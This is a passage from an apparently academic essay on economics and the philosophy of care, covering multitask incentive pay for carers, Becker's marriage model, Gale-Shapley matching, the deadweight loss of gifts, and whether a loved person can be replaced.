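Here V₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measurable task, and V₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The worker gives up k units of unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort. R is larger when the worker dislikes risk more and when the measure is less accurate, because a bonus then exposes her to more luck. The top line is the value of the extra baths minus the value of the attention they displace.

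If the employer can count baths perfectly, R is zero. Suppose an extra hour of baths is worth £20 and displaces 0.8 hours of attention. If attention is worth £15 an hour, the best bonus is 20 − 12, or £8 per bath. If attention is worth £25 an hour, the best bonus is zero, even though baths are valuable and the employer can measure them exactly. If attention is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the employer would charge the carer for each bath. But if she can avoid the charge by giving fewer baths, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests that paying nothing extra may be the best the employer can do.

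The result depends on how the tasks affect each other. Some carers may find it easier to talk to people while bathing them. Then k can be negative, and a bonus for baths also increases attention. Flat pay also works well only if the carer is willing to work without a bonus. If she would stop after 4 hours, 2 on each task, the day's value would be 2, less than the 2.65 under the bonus. With an even split, flat pay is better only if she works more than about 5.3 hours.

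Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with research on electronics companies, which were more likely to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when an individual's sales were hard to measure. This fits the model, in which employees have weaker incentives than independent contractors. But selling components is very different from nursing, so the research is only weak evidence about care.

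### Choosing what is worse for oneself

The argument for markets also assumes that satisfying people's preferences promotes their welfare. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) criticised the idea that people always pursue their own interests. As Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, his argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment.

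Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) quotes Sen's example of someone who feels sick on learning that others are being tortured. Commitment means acting for a reason other than one's own welfare, even when one expects to end up worse off. A daughter who nurses her father because his distress distresses her acts from sympathy. She acts from commitment if she nurses him because she promised her mother she would, and would be happier if she had never made the promise.

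Sen called acting from sympathy egoistic in one sense, since a sympathetic person is pleased when others are pleased. Peacock argues that she need not act in order to feel better. The daughter may aim only to relieve her father's pain, even if she feels better as a result. He also argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare she expects. So a daughter who keeps her promise can be acting from commitment even if she turns out to enjoy the work.

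The first theorem can fail when people feel sympathy, because one person's welfare then depends on what happens to another. If two sisters are both unhappy when their father is lonely, each benefits when the other visits him. Each may therefore wait for the other to go, and he may get fewer visits than they would both choose if they could agree on a schedule.

Commitment instead weakens the link between preference and welfare. The daughter chose to nurse her father, so an economist could reply that she must prefer to. This is true by definition if preferring something just means choosing it, but then satisfying her preference may make her life worse. If preferring something means that it is better for her, she has not chosen what she prefers, and the proof of the first theorem would not apply to her because it assumes that people choose the best option they can afford.

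*Sen on Economic Rationality* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists use a single preference ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that someone who saw no difference between these "must be a bit of a fool".

Promises and a sense of duty often keep people caring for others, but they matter little when someone buys bread. An employer who knows that a carer will not abandon her patients may offer her less, so a low wage can reflect her commitment rather than how easy she finds the work.

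### Wants that people would rather not have

Sen's remedy was to add metarankings, his term for rankings of preference rankings. One evening a father may want to watch another episode of a television series more than he wants to read to his son, and also wish that he wanted it less. The phrase "preference pollution" expresses concern about such wants. George (2001) argues that markets handle them badly even by the usual economic definition of efficiency. His examples include gambling, credit and entertainment.

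The father's case shows how this could happen. When a streaming company makes a series harder to stop watching, it gains a viewer by giving him a want he would have paid to avoid. He never agreed to the change, and no price reflects the harm to him. Once he has the want, though, satisfying it looks like any other successful sale.

Parents, schools and religions shape people's wants too, so sellers' influence is not enough to condemn markets. Companies also sell help with unwanted desires, such as nicotine patches and software that blocks distracting websites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think markets make people more selfish and alienate them from relations of care, while some defenders think trade makes people more sociable. There is still reason to expect a bias against care, because a company can profit whenever the father wants another episode, but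 nobody makes much money when he wants to reread an old book to his son. The size of this bias depends on how people actually respond, which George's argument about efficiency cannot establish.

### What repairs to the market can achieve

Many economists would reply that these are reasons to repair markets rather than abandon them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders often blame a market's failures on the institutions around it. People may overuse a natural resource, for example, because nobody owns it and charges for its use. In care, governments can subsidise work that benefits strangers and regulate work that buyers cannot check. They can also rely more on non-profit providers, which cannot pay profits to owners and so have less to gain from saving money in ways families will not notice.

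Subsidies are best suited to the externality from raising children. A payment of £600 would be enough for the mother to give up her evening shift, and taxpayers would still gain £400. But the government cannot tell which parents would have read to their children anyway, so it would have to pay them too. Those extra payments would only move money from taxpayers to parents, but the taxes that fund them can discourage work.

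The writer Elinor Burkett, whose book *The Baby Boon* The American Prospect discusses, argues that nonparents should not have to support other people's children. This is a good objection to the claim that nonparents owe a debt, because people do not usually have to pay for benefits they never asked for. But the efficiency argument depends on whether subsidies change what parents do, not on whether nonparents owe anything. The existing system is not neutral either. Folbre (2021) argues that public policy has spread the benefits of children more successfully than the costs, and so has moved resources from parents to everyone else. Dissent's *Children as a Public Good* concludes that society as well as parents should be responsible for meeting children's needs.

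A subsidy can also reduce the care that has no price. Gautham and Folbre (2022) point out that many forms of public assistance in the United States, including the Earned Income Tax Credit for workers on low incomes, depend on having paid employment. This requirement leaves parents with less time for their children, and often with childcare to pay for. Official poverty thresholds ignore the lost time, so a family can rise above the poverty line while its children get less care. This is the kind of second-best problem Lipsey and Lancaster described, because subsidizing paid work draws parents away from unpaid care. Paid parental leave avoids this problem, but it cannot make a father spend the time with his daughter.

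Regulators have the same problem as the judge in the brothers' dispute. An inspector can check how many staff are on duty and whether they have filled in the records, but not how kindly they speak to residents at night. If a nursing home faces fines for poor records, its managers may shift staff from residents to paperwork, much as the bonus led the carer to give more baths and less attention. Non-profit managers cannot measure kindness either, although they may have less reason to cut it.

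Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee, who can earn a bonus, and the rest to another, on fixed pay. One person could give the baths and another could sit and talk. But the person giving the bath may be the one who would notice a bruise. Dividing the work this way can improve care, but it does not make attention verifiable, so it does not restore the theorem's guarantee of efficiency.

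The problems Sen and George identified remain even in a market that meets every condition of the theorem, because the theorem takes people's preferences as given. A government that restricts gambling advertisements has to decide which wants deserve less weight. George's approach offers some guidance, since officials can ask gamblers which of their own wants they would rather not have. Some places let gamblers join a register that obliges casinos to turn them away. For the daughter who promised to nurse her father, a government could pay someone to take over two nights a week. She could then keep her promise with less sacrifice, without an official deciding whether she should have made it.

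## Economic models of marriage and gifts

Some economists think the theory of choice can explain how people choose partners, share chores and pick presents, even though none of these has a price. Gary Becker made the most ambitious attempt in *A Theory of Marriage* (1974). The paper starts by assuming that people marry only if they expect to be better off than if they stayed single, and that they compete for partners as traders do, because many people are looking for one at the same time.

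In Becker's model, a household combines its members' time with the goods they buy to produce what they ultimately want, including meals, children, companionship and love. Households cannot sell these things to each other, but a husband and wife can divide them between themselves. Becker adds them up into a single quantity, the household's output. A man and a woman gain from marrying if they produce more together than they would apart. He thought they usually do, mainly because people want children of their own and cannot buy them as they can cleaning or cooking.

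### Who marries whom

Becker illustrates competition for partners with two men and two women. Call them Hugh and Ivan, and Jane and Kate. Each possible couple would produce the following output:

| | Jane | Kate |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 8 | 4 |
| Ivan | 9 | 7 |

Total output is highest when Hugh marries Jane and Ivan marries Kate (8 + 7 = 15). Ivan and Jane would be the most productive couple, but their marriage would leave Hugh and Kate with each other, and the total would be 9 + 4 = 13.

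Becker shows that competition leads to the total of 15, because the couples can divide their output so that nobody has a reason to change partners. Suppose Hugh takes 3 and Jane 5, while Ivan takes 5 and Kate 2. Ivan and Jane have 10 between them, so they cannot both gain by leaving to produce 9 together. Hugh and Kate have 5 between them and would produce only 4, so they cannot both gain either.

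The other pairing would be unstable however the couples divided what they produced. Hugh and Jane could produce 8 as a couple, so they would need at least 8 between them to stay apart. Ivan and Kate would likewise need at least 7. The four would therefore need at least 15 in total, but they would have only 13 to share.

The shares therefore work much as prices do. If both couples split their output equally, Ivan would get 3.5 and Jane 4, so they would leave their partners and produce 9 together. Kate has to give Ivan more than half to keep him. With these numbers, a division is stable only if Ivan gets between 1 and 3 units more than Hugh.

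Becker concluded that the marriage market acts as if it maximised the average gain over all marriages. This resembles the first welfare theorem, since people who look only for the best partner they can get produce a good result overall. But Becker's conclusion assumes that couples can divide their output however they like. One spouse can give the other more money or do more of the housework, but cannot easily give the other a larger share of their companionship, because they enjoy it together.

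The model also predicts which traits partners will share. If a well-educated husband adds more to output when his wife is well educated too, total output is largest when people marry others with similar education. If one partner's strength makes up for the other's weakness, total output is largest when opposites marry. Becker expected people to marry others like themselves in most respects, but expected high earners to marry low earners, so that one partner could specialise in paid work and the other in work at home.

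For the same reason, he predicted that marriage would become less attractive as women's wages rose towards men's. He cited research showing that a smaller share of people were married in American states where women earned more relative to men. This is weak evidence, since women may have trained for better-paid jobs because they were less likely to marry.

### Matching without prices

The outcome can change if couples cannot bargain. Suppose each couple has to split its output equally. Both men prefer Jane, since marrying her would give Hugh 4 and Ivan 4.5. Both women prefer Ivan. So Ivan and Jane marry, Hugh and Kate marry, and the total is only 13.

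The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley studied matching of this kind, in which people rank possible partners but don't negotiate terms. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, call a set of marriages unstable if it leaves a man and a woman who would both rather be married to each other than to their actual partners. They proved that a stable set always exists, whatever people's rankings, by describing a procedure that finds one. With equal numbers of men and women, it works as follows:

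1. Each man proposes to the woman he ranks highest.
2. Each woman who receives proposals rejects all but the man she likes best. She keeps him waiting in case someone better proposes later.
3. Each rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list. Each woman compares any new proposals with the man she has kept waiting, keeps the one she likes best and rejects the rest.
4. The men and women repeat step 3 until every woman has received a proposal. Each woman then marries the man she has kept waiting.

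Economists call this procedure deferred acceptance. With equal splits, Hugh and Ivan both propose to Jane, who rejects Hugh. He then proposes to Kate, and the procedure ends.

To see why the result is stable, suppose John prefers Mary to his own wife. He must have proposed to Mary earlier, and she must have rejected him for someone she liked better. Any later switch she made must have been to a man she liked even more, so she prefers her husband to John.

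Stability is a weak standard. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, three men each have a different favourite, and each woman ranks last the man who likes her best. If the men propose, every man gets his first choice and every woman her last. This is stable because no man would leave. If the women propose, the reverse happens, and that is also stable. So is a third arrangement, in which everyone gets their second choice. In general, everyone on the proposing side does at least as well as in any other stable arrangement. Choosing among the three on grounds of welfare would again require comparing the men's gains with the women's losses.

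Gale and Shapley also showed that a stable arrangement may not exist when people pair up within a single group. Suppose four boys are choosing roommates. The first boy's top choice is the second, the second's is the third, and the third's is the first, and all three rank the fourth boy last. Whoever shares with the fourth boy wants to move out, and one of the other two is always willing to take him in. The same could happen if four people each wanted one best friend, so the theorem is less reassuring about friendship than about marriage between men and women.

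*Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* describes several systems that now use the procedure to assign workers to jobs and, in Boston and New York City, children to schools. Nobody assigns spouses this way, and Gale and Shapley called their marriage problem "mathematical make-believe". But people who search freely for partners might end up with similar matches.

### A test on a dating site

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, tested this with data from an American dating site. They estimated the preferences of 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego from which profiles they viewed and which of those people they e-mailed. They then ran deferred acceptance on these preferences and compared the predicted couples with the actual matches. They counted two users as a match if both had sent contact details or phrases such as "let's meet", but could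 not tell whether the two met.

The estimates used only first contacts, and only 4.3% of the men's first e-mails led to a match, so this was a real test. The researchers also adjusted their sample to resemble the general population and predicted how similar married couples would be. The table shows the correlation between partners for several traits. A correlation of 1 would mean that the partners' traits rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that they have no such relationship.

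| Trait | Online matches | Predicted | Marriages | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.34–0.54 | 0.18 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.31–0.63 | 0.28 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The model predicted online matches well, except on looks and height, but it greatly underestimated how similar married couples are in education. One likely reason is that people often meet their spouses at college or at work. Some of the users' e-mails may also have been mistakes that they would correct before marrying. When Hitsch and colleagues removed the unexplained part of users' choices on this assumption, the predicted correlation rose to 0.53 for education, but it also rose to 0.33 for income, three times the real figure.

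Becker predicted that high earners marry low earners, but spouses' incomes have a weak positive correlation. The tendency he described could still exist. If people marry others with similar education, that might hide it, since people with similar education often have similar earnings.

The model predicts general patterns, such as that a woman of 40 will probably match with a man of about her age, but not which individuals will form a couple. In the simulations, how much each person likes each possible partner is partly random, so every run produces different couples.

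Hitsch and colleagues also asked whether a central matchmaker using deferred acceptance could have matched the users better than they matched themselves. It appeared to give men partners 4.6% higher in their rankings, and women 3.8%. But the researchers' way of estimating these gains overstates them. When they applied it to simulated matches that deferred acceptance had already produced, it showed even larger gains, although no real improvement was possible. So the users seem to have done about as well as they could, judged by what they wanted when they read the profiles. The data do not show how well matched users would have got on.

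More recent evidence suggests that search obstacles matter more than this. In *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a dating platform where finding out whether someone likes you normally has a cost. Users who got this information free matched with people less like themselves. Some of the similarity between partners may therefore come from search obstacles rather than a preference for similar people. *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, apparently an earlier draft of the same study, estimated that these obstacles made matches on the platform significantly less efficient.

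### Selfish children and generous parents

Becker's basic model of marriage does not require partners to care about each other. He added caring in a second part of the paper. Elsewhere, he argued that one generous person can be enough to make a whole family cooperate, which he called the "rotten kid" theorem.

Suppose a mother has £60,000 and her selfish son has £20,000. She cares about his spending as much as her own, so she gives him £20,000 and they have £40,000 each. Now the son finds a way to gain £5,000 that would cost his mother £10,000. If he took it, the family would have £75,000. She would again divide the money equally, and he would end up with £37,500 instead of £40,000. So he turns it down out of self-interest. He would even give up £5,000 to bring her £10,000, because they would then have £42,500 each.

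This depends on the mother giving him money. If she had £20,000 and he had £60,000, she would give him nothing, and he could take the £5,000 at her expense and keep it. It also depends on her giving it after he acts. If she hands over £20,000 in January, he has no financial reason to consider her in February. But if he knows she will rescue him later, he may spend his savings too soon.

The economist Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1989 that the theorem generally fails when family members care about things other than money, unless their preferences take a special form. Suppose the son could earn £20 by working an extra hour, but an hour's rest is worth £15 to him. The family as a whole gains if he works, but if his mother divides their income equally, he keeps only £10 of his pay, so he rests. She could compensate him for his effort if she knew how tiring the work was. Patience with a sick grandparent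 is at least as hard to judge, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that families will provide the right amount of care.

Evidence also suggests that parents do not adjust their gifts so precisely. The model implies that if the son had £1 less and his mother £1 more, she would give him £1 more. Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested this in 1997 with data on American families. They estimated that moving a dollar from a child to parents who were already helping raised the parents' gift by less than 13 cents. Parents may love their children as much as Becker supposed, but they do not seem to treat the family's money as shared.

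### Whether presents waste money

Presents raise a similar problem, because the giver chooses what somebody else will have. Suppose an aunt spends $40 on a jumper that her nephew would have paid only $25 for. With $40 in cash, he could have bought the jumper or something he liked better. The $15 difference is a deadweight loss, a cost to one person that brings no benefit to anyone else.

In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) tried to measure this loss by surveying students at Yale. In January 1993, 86 students estimated that their Christmas presents had cost $438 on average. They said they would have paid $313 for them, leaving aside sentimental value. In March, 58 students gave the amount of cash they would have found as good as each present, again leaving aside sentimental value. By this measure, presents that had cost an estimated $509 were worth $462 to them. People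 usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel thought the true value lay between the two measures. He concluded that giving presents destroys between a tenth and a third of their value.

In the March survey, presents other than cash were worth 99% of their price to the recipient on average when they came from friends, compared with 64% for aunts and uncles and 63% for grandparents. The figure for friends is uncertain because it comes from only 31 presents, but the pattern is plausible, since a friend of the same age is more likely to know what a student wants. Grandparents were also the most likely to give cash or gift certificates, which suggests that some of them knew they might not choose well.

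Sara Solnick and David Hemenway got the opposite result in 1996. They asked a wider range of adults how much money would have made them "equally happy", and found that presents were worth 214% of their cost on average. The median was only 111%, according to the American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015), so a minority of highly valued presents raised the average. *Gift-giving and deadweight loss* (Principe and Eisenhauer, 2009) reviews several explanations for the disagreement. Solnick and Hemenway asked about only three presents per person, and Waldfogel suspected that people had picked their favourites. Bradley Ruffle and Orit Tykocinski found that the words "equally happy" led people to give higher values.

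John List and Jason Shogren avoided hypothetical questions by offering students real money for their presents in an auction. They found that the students valued the presents at 121% to 135% of their cost. But the students already owned the presents, which may have made them ask for more.

Earlier surveys had relied on recipients' guesses about prices, so Principe and Eisenhauer had 105 students look up the actual prices or ask the givers. The guesses averaged $228, compared with an actual average of $225, and the presents still lost about 7% of their value. Gift cards lost about 14%, although they leave more of the choice to the recipient.

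These studies do not establish that there is any loss, let alone a large one. They also leave out sentimental value, which is often the reason for giving a present. Principe and Eisenhauer defend this omission on the grounds that a recipient who treasures a present because of who gave it might have treasured a different one from the same person even more. That is a good reason to ignore sentiment when comparing a scarf with a book, but a poor one when comparing a scarf with cash, because the scarf may carry sentimental value that the cash would not. The American Economic Association reports that only 17% of 45 economists surveyed agreed that giving specific presents is inefficient compared with giving cash.

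### Signalling love or expressing it

Many economists explain presents as signals, meaning actions that take money, time or effort and reveal something other people cannot observe directly. In Boston Review, Michael Sandel quotes the explanation in Gregory Mankiw's widely used economics textbook. A man knows whether he loves his girlfriend, and she would like to know too. Finding a good present takes time and effort, so choosing one gives her evidence that he loves her. Colin Camerer argued that even an inefficient present can be useful, because someone who accepts it shows that she wants a lasting relationship.

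Sandel replies that signalling love is not the same as expressing it. In his view, love is mainly a way of being with and responding to another person, and an attentive present is part of that love rather than information about it. He adds that if love were just private information, cash would work as well as a present, since a larger payment would send a stronger signal.

His point about cash is not a good objection to Mankiw, because the signalling theory can explain why cash is a poor present from a boyfriend. A signal works only if people who lack the quality in question find it harder to send. A rich man can easily give $500 to a woman he barely knows, but he would find it harder to remember that she once mentioned a book she lost as a child.

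Sandel's distinction is more convincing when a gift has nothing left to reveal about the giver's love. Suppose a couple have been married for forty years and neither doubts the other's love. An economist could say that the husband's birthday present still reassures his wife that nothing has changed, so suppose also that she can read his mind and knows he loves her as much as ever. If she would still be hurt when he forgot her birthday, the present must matter for some reason besides the information it gives her. Most people would probably expect her to be hurt, which suggests signalling is only part of the explanation.

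### When an equally good partner arrives

Becker's model can explain why a person's share of the gains from marriage depends on who else is available, but it does so by treating equally productive partners as interchangeable. Suppose that single people produce nothing and that Lucy moves to town. Like Jane, she would produce 8 units with Hugh or 9 with Ivan. Total output is now largest, at 17, if Jane and Lucy marry the two men and Kate stays single. But Kate would accept almost nothing to marry Ivan, so he could get nearly 7 with her. Ivan's wife can therefore get at most 2 of their 9 units. Hugh's wife cannot get more than that either, because he could offer the other woman slightly more than she gets from Ivan. Jane's share falls from 5 to 2 or less, although she and Hugh would still produce 8 together.

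Shares may shift this way when people are still looking for partners, but this is a strange description of a loving marriage. Hugh would not expect Jane to do more of the washing-up because Lucy had arrived. Becker partly answers this objection by counting attachments as investments that a couple make in their marriage. After ten years together, Hugh and Jane would produce more than Hugh and Lucy could, which helps explain why couples stay together when someone slightly more attractive comes along. But the model still implies that Hugh would lose nothing by exchanging Jane for a woman with whom he would produce just as much, even after counting what he and Jane had built together.

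Gale and Shapley do not need this assumption, because each man in their model ranks particular women. Hugh can put Jane first simply because she is Jane. But his ranking shows only whom he would choose next if he lost her, not whether that person could make up for the loss.

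## Whether a loved person can be replaced

Suppose Hugh loves Jane because she is witty and kind. If Lucy is wittier and kinder, he seems to have more reason to love Lucy. Philosophers call this the trading-up problem, after a phrase of Robert Nozick's. Similarly, if someone made an exact copy of Jane, Hugh would seem to have just as much reason to love the copy. Yet most people would doubt that he loved Jane if he were willing to exchange her for either.

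Some philosophers have concluded that we should love qualities rather than people, or that we already do. In Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima teaches that someone who loves one beautiful body should realise that others are just as beautiful, and should eventually come to love goodness itself. Pascal pointed out that a man who loves a woman for her beauty will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it. He thought the same was true of love for someone's judgement or memory, and concluded that "we never love anyone, but only qualities".

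Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, answers Pascal with a thought experiment. A close friend is about to leave forever for a planet exactly like Earth, where her life will go just as well. A perfect copy will take over her job and friendships here. Most people would feel that they had lost something, although the copy has every quality they liked in her. You might feel insulted if you were the one leaving and your friend didn't mind. Grau also rejects Pascal's assumption that apart from someone's qualities there is only a featureless self to love. A table is brown and wooden, but it is neither a bundle of qualities nor a mysterious thing hidden behind them. In the same way, Hugh can love Jane, who is witty, without loving either wit in general or something hidden inside her.

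The thought experiment suggests that people love individuals, but not that it is reasonable to do so. It also leaves open what a replacement would have to achieve. Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, says that a replacement fully compensates for a loss if it cancels the loss. A new copy of a lost book usually does this, but if the old copy had notes in the margins, the new one cancels only part of the loss. Suppose a small child called Ada died and her parents adopted Eva, who has all of Ada's good qualities and also sleeps better. They might come to love Eva, which might make their grief easier to live with. But nobody would expect the grief to shrink in proportion to how closely Eva resembled Ada.

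Kreft thinks a theory of love has to explain two things about such cases. Losing Ada injures her parents in a way it does not injure strangers, even those who agree that nothing could replace her. And if the parents had swapped Ada for Eva in a moment of confusion, they would later feel that they had wronged Ada, even if she were happier with her new family.

### Love for someone with no equivalent

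One influential answer starts from Immanuel Kant's contrast between price and dignity. For Kant, something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it has no equivalent. He thought people have dignity because they can act for reasons. In 1999 David Velleman argued that love is a response to this dignity. He reasoned that we need to compare things when deciding which to bring about, but a person already exists, so we can appreciate her without ranking her. On his view, respect is the least that her dignity requires of us, and love goes further by lowering the defences that normally stop other people from affecting us. Van Fossen's *Finite Love* quotes Velleman's description of valuing someone as irreplaceable, which involves "an unwillingness to replace her or to size her up against potential replacements".

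On this view, Lucy's greater wit is irrelevant, and a copy of Jane would be another person with her own dignity. But everyone has dignity, and Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, remarks that Velleman makes people special only in the sense in which preschool children learn that everyone is special. That would not satisfy someone who wants to be special to Hugh. Velleman holds that a lover really sees the value that someone who merely respects a person acknowledges. Kreft objects that this is like the difference between witnessing a car crash and reading about one, whereas losing someone you love is more like being in the crash. Lord (2026), who also defends a Kantian account of love, adds further ideas to explain partiality, the special treatment people give to those they love.

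Kreft's own solution is to add a desire. She argues that to love Jane is to want to be in "deep conversation" with her, which means wanting to understand her most basic beliefs and values, to have her understand one's own, and to develop them together. The conversation need not use words, so throwing a baby in the air and catching it can count, as can looking at a beetle together. The desire must also be important to the lover, have no time limit and not be a means to something else. On her account, Jane's dignity explains why treating her as replaceable would wrong her, and Hugh's desire explains why losing her would injure him more than it would a stranger.

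This fits the common wish to be loved back, since a conversation needs two people. But it may exclude too much. Kreft accepts that if we do not care what a cranky grandfather thinks and feels about the things that matter most to him, we may be fond of him but do not love him, though many grandchildren would disagree. Her account also requires Hugh to want to talk with Jane in particular, and Jane's dignity cannot explain why he does, because Lucy has dignity too. Kreft suspects that there is no further reason, only a psychological explanation, such as how well Hugh can read Jane's expressions.

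### Love without reasons

Harry Frankfurt took this thought further and argued that love does not need reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), he regarded love as a matter of the will, meaning the stable motives that guide what a person does, rather than of feelings or opinions. In his view, people become valuable to us because we love them, and our love does not depend on first judging them to be valuable. He said that he loved his children before they were born, when he knew almost nothing about them.

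His main argument is that reasons are general. Someone who wants to help the poor can help any poor person. Similarly, any quality that gave Frankfurt a reason to love his daughter would give him the same reason to love another child who had it. If he cares about her for her own sake, and not as an example of something or a means to something else, another child cannot replace her.

Troy Jollimore objects, and Bagley agrees, that Frankfurt's account would allow love for almost anything. Jollimore imagines a man devoted to a 1959 baseball card although he sees nothing about it worth caring about. He doesn't admire the player or value the card's rarity. His devotion seems more like a compulsion than love. Frankfurt's account also has trouble explaining the guilt Ada's parents would feel if they swapped her. They might be angry with themselves for acting against their own deepest aims, but Kreft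 sees nothing in the account to explain why they would feel they had wronged Ada.

### Relationships and shared history

Niko Kolodny argues that the reason for loving someone is one's relationship with them. This kind of reason is general, yet it picks out particular people. Every parent can have the reason "she is my daughter", but it directs each parent to a different child. Likewise, Hugh loves Jane because she is his wife, and he has no such relationship with Lucy or with a copy of Jane. This also explains why it would be alarming if your closest friend suddenly meant nothing to you, although neither of you had changed. If dignity merely permitted love, love's sudden disappearance would not be irrational.

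Unrequited love is a problem for Kolodny, since the lover may have no relationship to value. He replies that people in such cases feel attraction, and that the deeper concern that belongs to love would be inappropriate. Bagley finds this only partly convincing, and has a broader worry. Parents at a school concert enjoy the playing because the child is theirs, but we would feel patronised if our friends enjoyed our jokes because we were their friends. We want them to like the jokes, and to value the friendship partly because of the jokes.

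Kreft's objection to Kolodny concerns grief. Suppose parents lose a child and later have another, and their relationship with the second child is just as valuable. They have as many valuable relationships as before, but nothing has made up for the child who died. Kolodny could answer that they valued that particular relationship, not just a relationship of that type. But people have a unique relationship with almost everyone they meet, including their dentist, so he still has to appeal to the type of relationship to explain why some relationships justify love and others do not.

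The type might explain why a relationship matters without making its members interchangeable. In the case of gratitude, anyone who helps you deserves thanks, but you cannot thank one helper by thanking another. Kate Abramson and Adam Leite developed a similar account of love. Kreft replies that it explains what Hugh owes Jane but not why her death would devastate him, since owing a person something is different from valuing her.

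According to Grau, the value lies in the loved person, and history explains why only she has it. Most people would not accept a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* in place of the original, because Leonardo never touched the copy. A parent may treasure a child's drawing that has no artistic merit. Grau says such things have "unique value", meaning that we value them for their own sake because of a history that nothing else shares. Two people who love each other acquire such a history by acting together over time. A copy of Jane made this morning might seem to remember Jane's wedding but would not have taken part in it.

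A thing's history makes it irreplaceable only if nothing else shares the relevant part of that history. Grau's example is a collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played. The collector would refuse a new copy, but may happily exchange one guitar Hendrix played for another. In *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability*, Díez and Iacona (2021) think the same problem arises with people. Suppose Alf values Betty partly because they painted their house together. He may have painted a house with another woman too, and it does not follow that he would love her. Listing every detail of Alf and Betty's past would single out Betty, but most of those details have nothing to do with love.

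This is a good objection to the claim that a shared past is a sufficient reason for love, but a weaker one to the claim that the past ties an existing love to one person. Grau allows that Betty's qualities may have first attracted Alf, and that his attachment may be partly unreasoned without being irrational.

### How qualities can justify love

Qualities also seem to matter after love has begun. In another of Díez and Iacona's examples, Alf and Betty fall in love and move in together, and after a year Alf starts spending every night playing video games with his friends. He is still the same individual with the same past, but if Betty stops loving him, many people would agree that she has a reason.

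Van Fossen argues that love can depend on a person's qualities without depending on comparisons with other people. You can check that a parcel weighs over two kilos without asking whether another parcel is heavier. Similarly, Jane's wit and kindness may be good enough to make her worth loving, and if they are, it does not matter that Lucy has more of both. The standard does not fall when nobody better is available, so loving Jane in this way differs from settling for her. This view also helps explain when people should leave. Someone with a cruel partner has good reason to go, whether or not a kinder person is available, because the partner falls below the standard.

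The threshold removes Hugh's reason to trade up from Jane to Lucy, but Lucy is above it too, so it does not explain what would be wrong with exchanging one for the other. Van Fossen leaves that question aside. Kreft raises it as an objection to anyone who says that good qualities permit love without requiring it. If good qualities only permit love, Hugh could reasonably stay with Jane or switch to Lucy, but being willing to switch on such grounds seems incompatible with loving Jane.

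Naar, in *The possibility of fitting love*, tries to fill this gap by appealing to both the loved person's qualities and the relationship. A cliff is dangerous wherever you are, but you have reason to be afraid only when you are near it. Likewise, Jane's kindness makes her lovable in general, but Hugh has a special reason to love her because he has experienced it in their life together. He may have heard that Lucy is kinder, but he doesn't have the same reason to love her because he hasn't experienced her kindness himself.

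Díez and Iacona reply that Hugh could have come to know someone else's kindness in the same way. They accept that a perfect copy would be equally lovable in one sense. In their example, Alf has every reason to think the supermarket is open at five o'clock on a Friday, but it has just closed unexpectedly. He has a reason to go given his evidence, but not given the facts. Similarly, Romeo knows Juliet's qualities at first hand, so his evidence can justify him in treating her as irreplaceable. But if a copy had every quality that matters to his love, then given the facts, the copy would be just as suitable for him to love.

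A reason to love a copy of Juliet is not a reason to stop loving Juliet, and someone equally lovable need not make up for her loss. Parents may find their two children equally lovable, yet neither child could compensate them for the death of the other. So a person's qualities can help to justify love without making that person replaceable, as long as something else, such as a shared history, ties the love to them.

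A person's qualities are unlikely to be the whole justification for loving them. Bagley says that knowing how to treat you when you are in a bad mood is just as valuable in a valet as in a partner. He concludes that there are several kinds of love, with different reasons behind them: a person's humanity, a relationship, gratitude and trust, beauty, or values that two people develop together. This seems more plausible than a single justification for loving a newborn baby, an old friend and someone who doesn't love you back.

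### Friends who are replaceable in a role

Some friends can be replaced. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished friendships based on utility, on pleasure and on character. In the first kind, people like each other for the benefits they get, and in the second, because they have fun together. He thought both kinds end easily, because people stop being useful or their tastes change. In a friendship of character, each person cares about the other for who they are and wants good things for the other's sake. Such friendships are rare and take time to form.

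One friend can fill all three roles. Suppose Maya and Priya drive to work together, play tennis on Thursdays and have confided in each other for twenty years. When Priya moves abroad, another colleague can share the car, and a bus pass at £25 a week would do nearly as well. Someone at the club can play tennis with Maya, perhaps better than Priya did. Maya may have no complaint about either replacement and still miss Priya. Kreft similarly allows that if someone you love is also your doctor or lawyer, you may look for a better doctor or lawyer without wronging that person.

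Aristotle's categories do not by themselves show that Priya is irreplaceable as a friend of character, because somebody else could be equally honest and brave. His remark that such friendships take time suggests a better explanation, since a new friend of equal virtue would not have shared those twenty years with Maya.

### What a price can track

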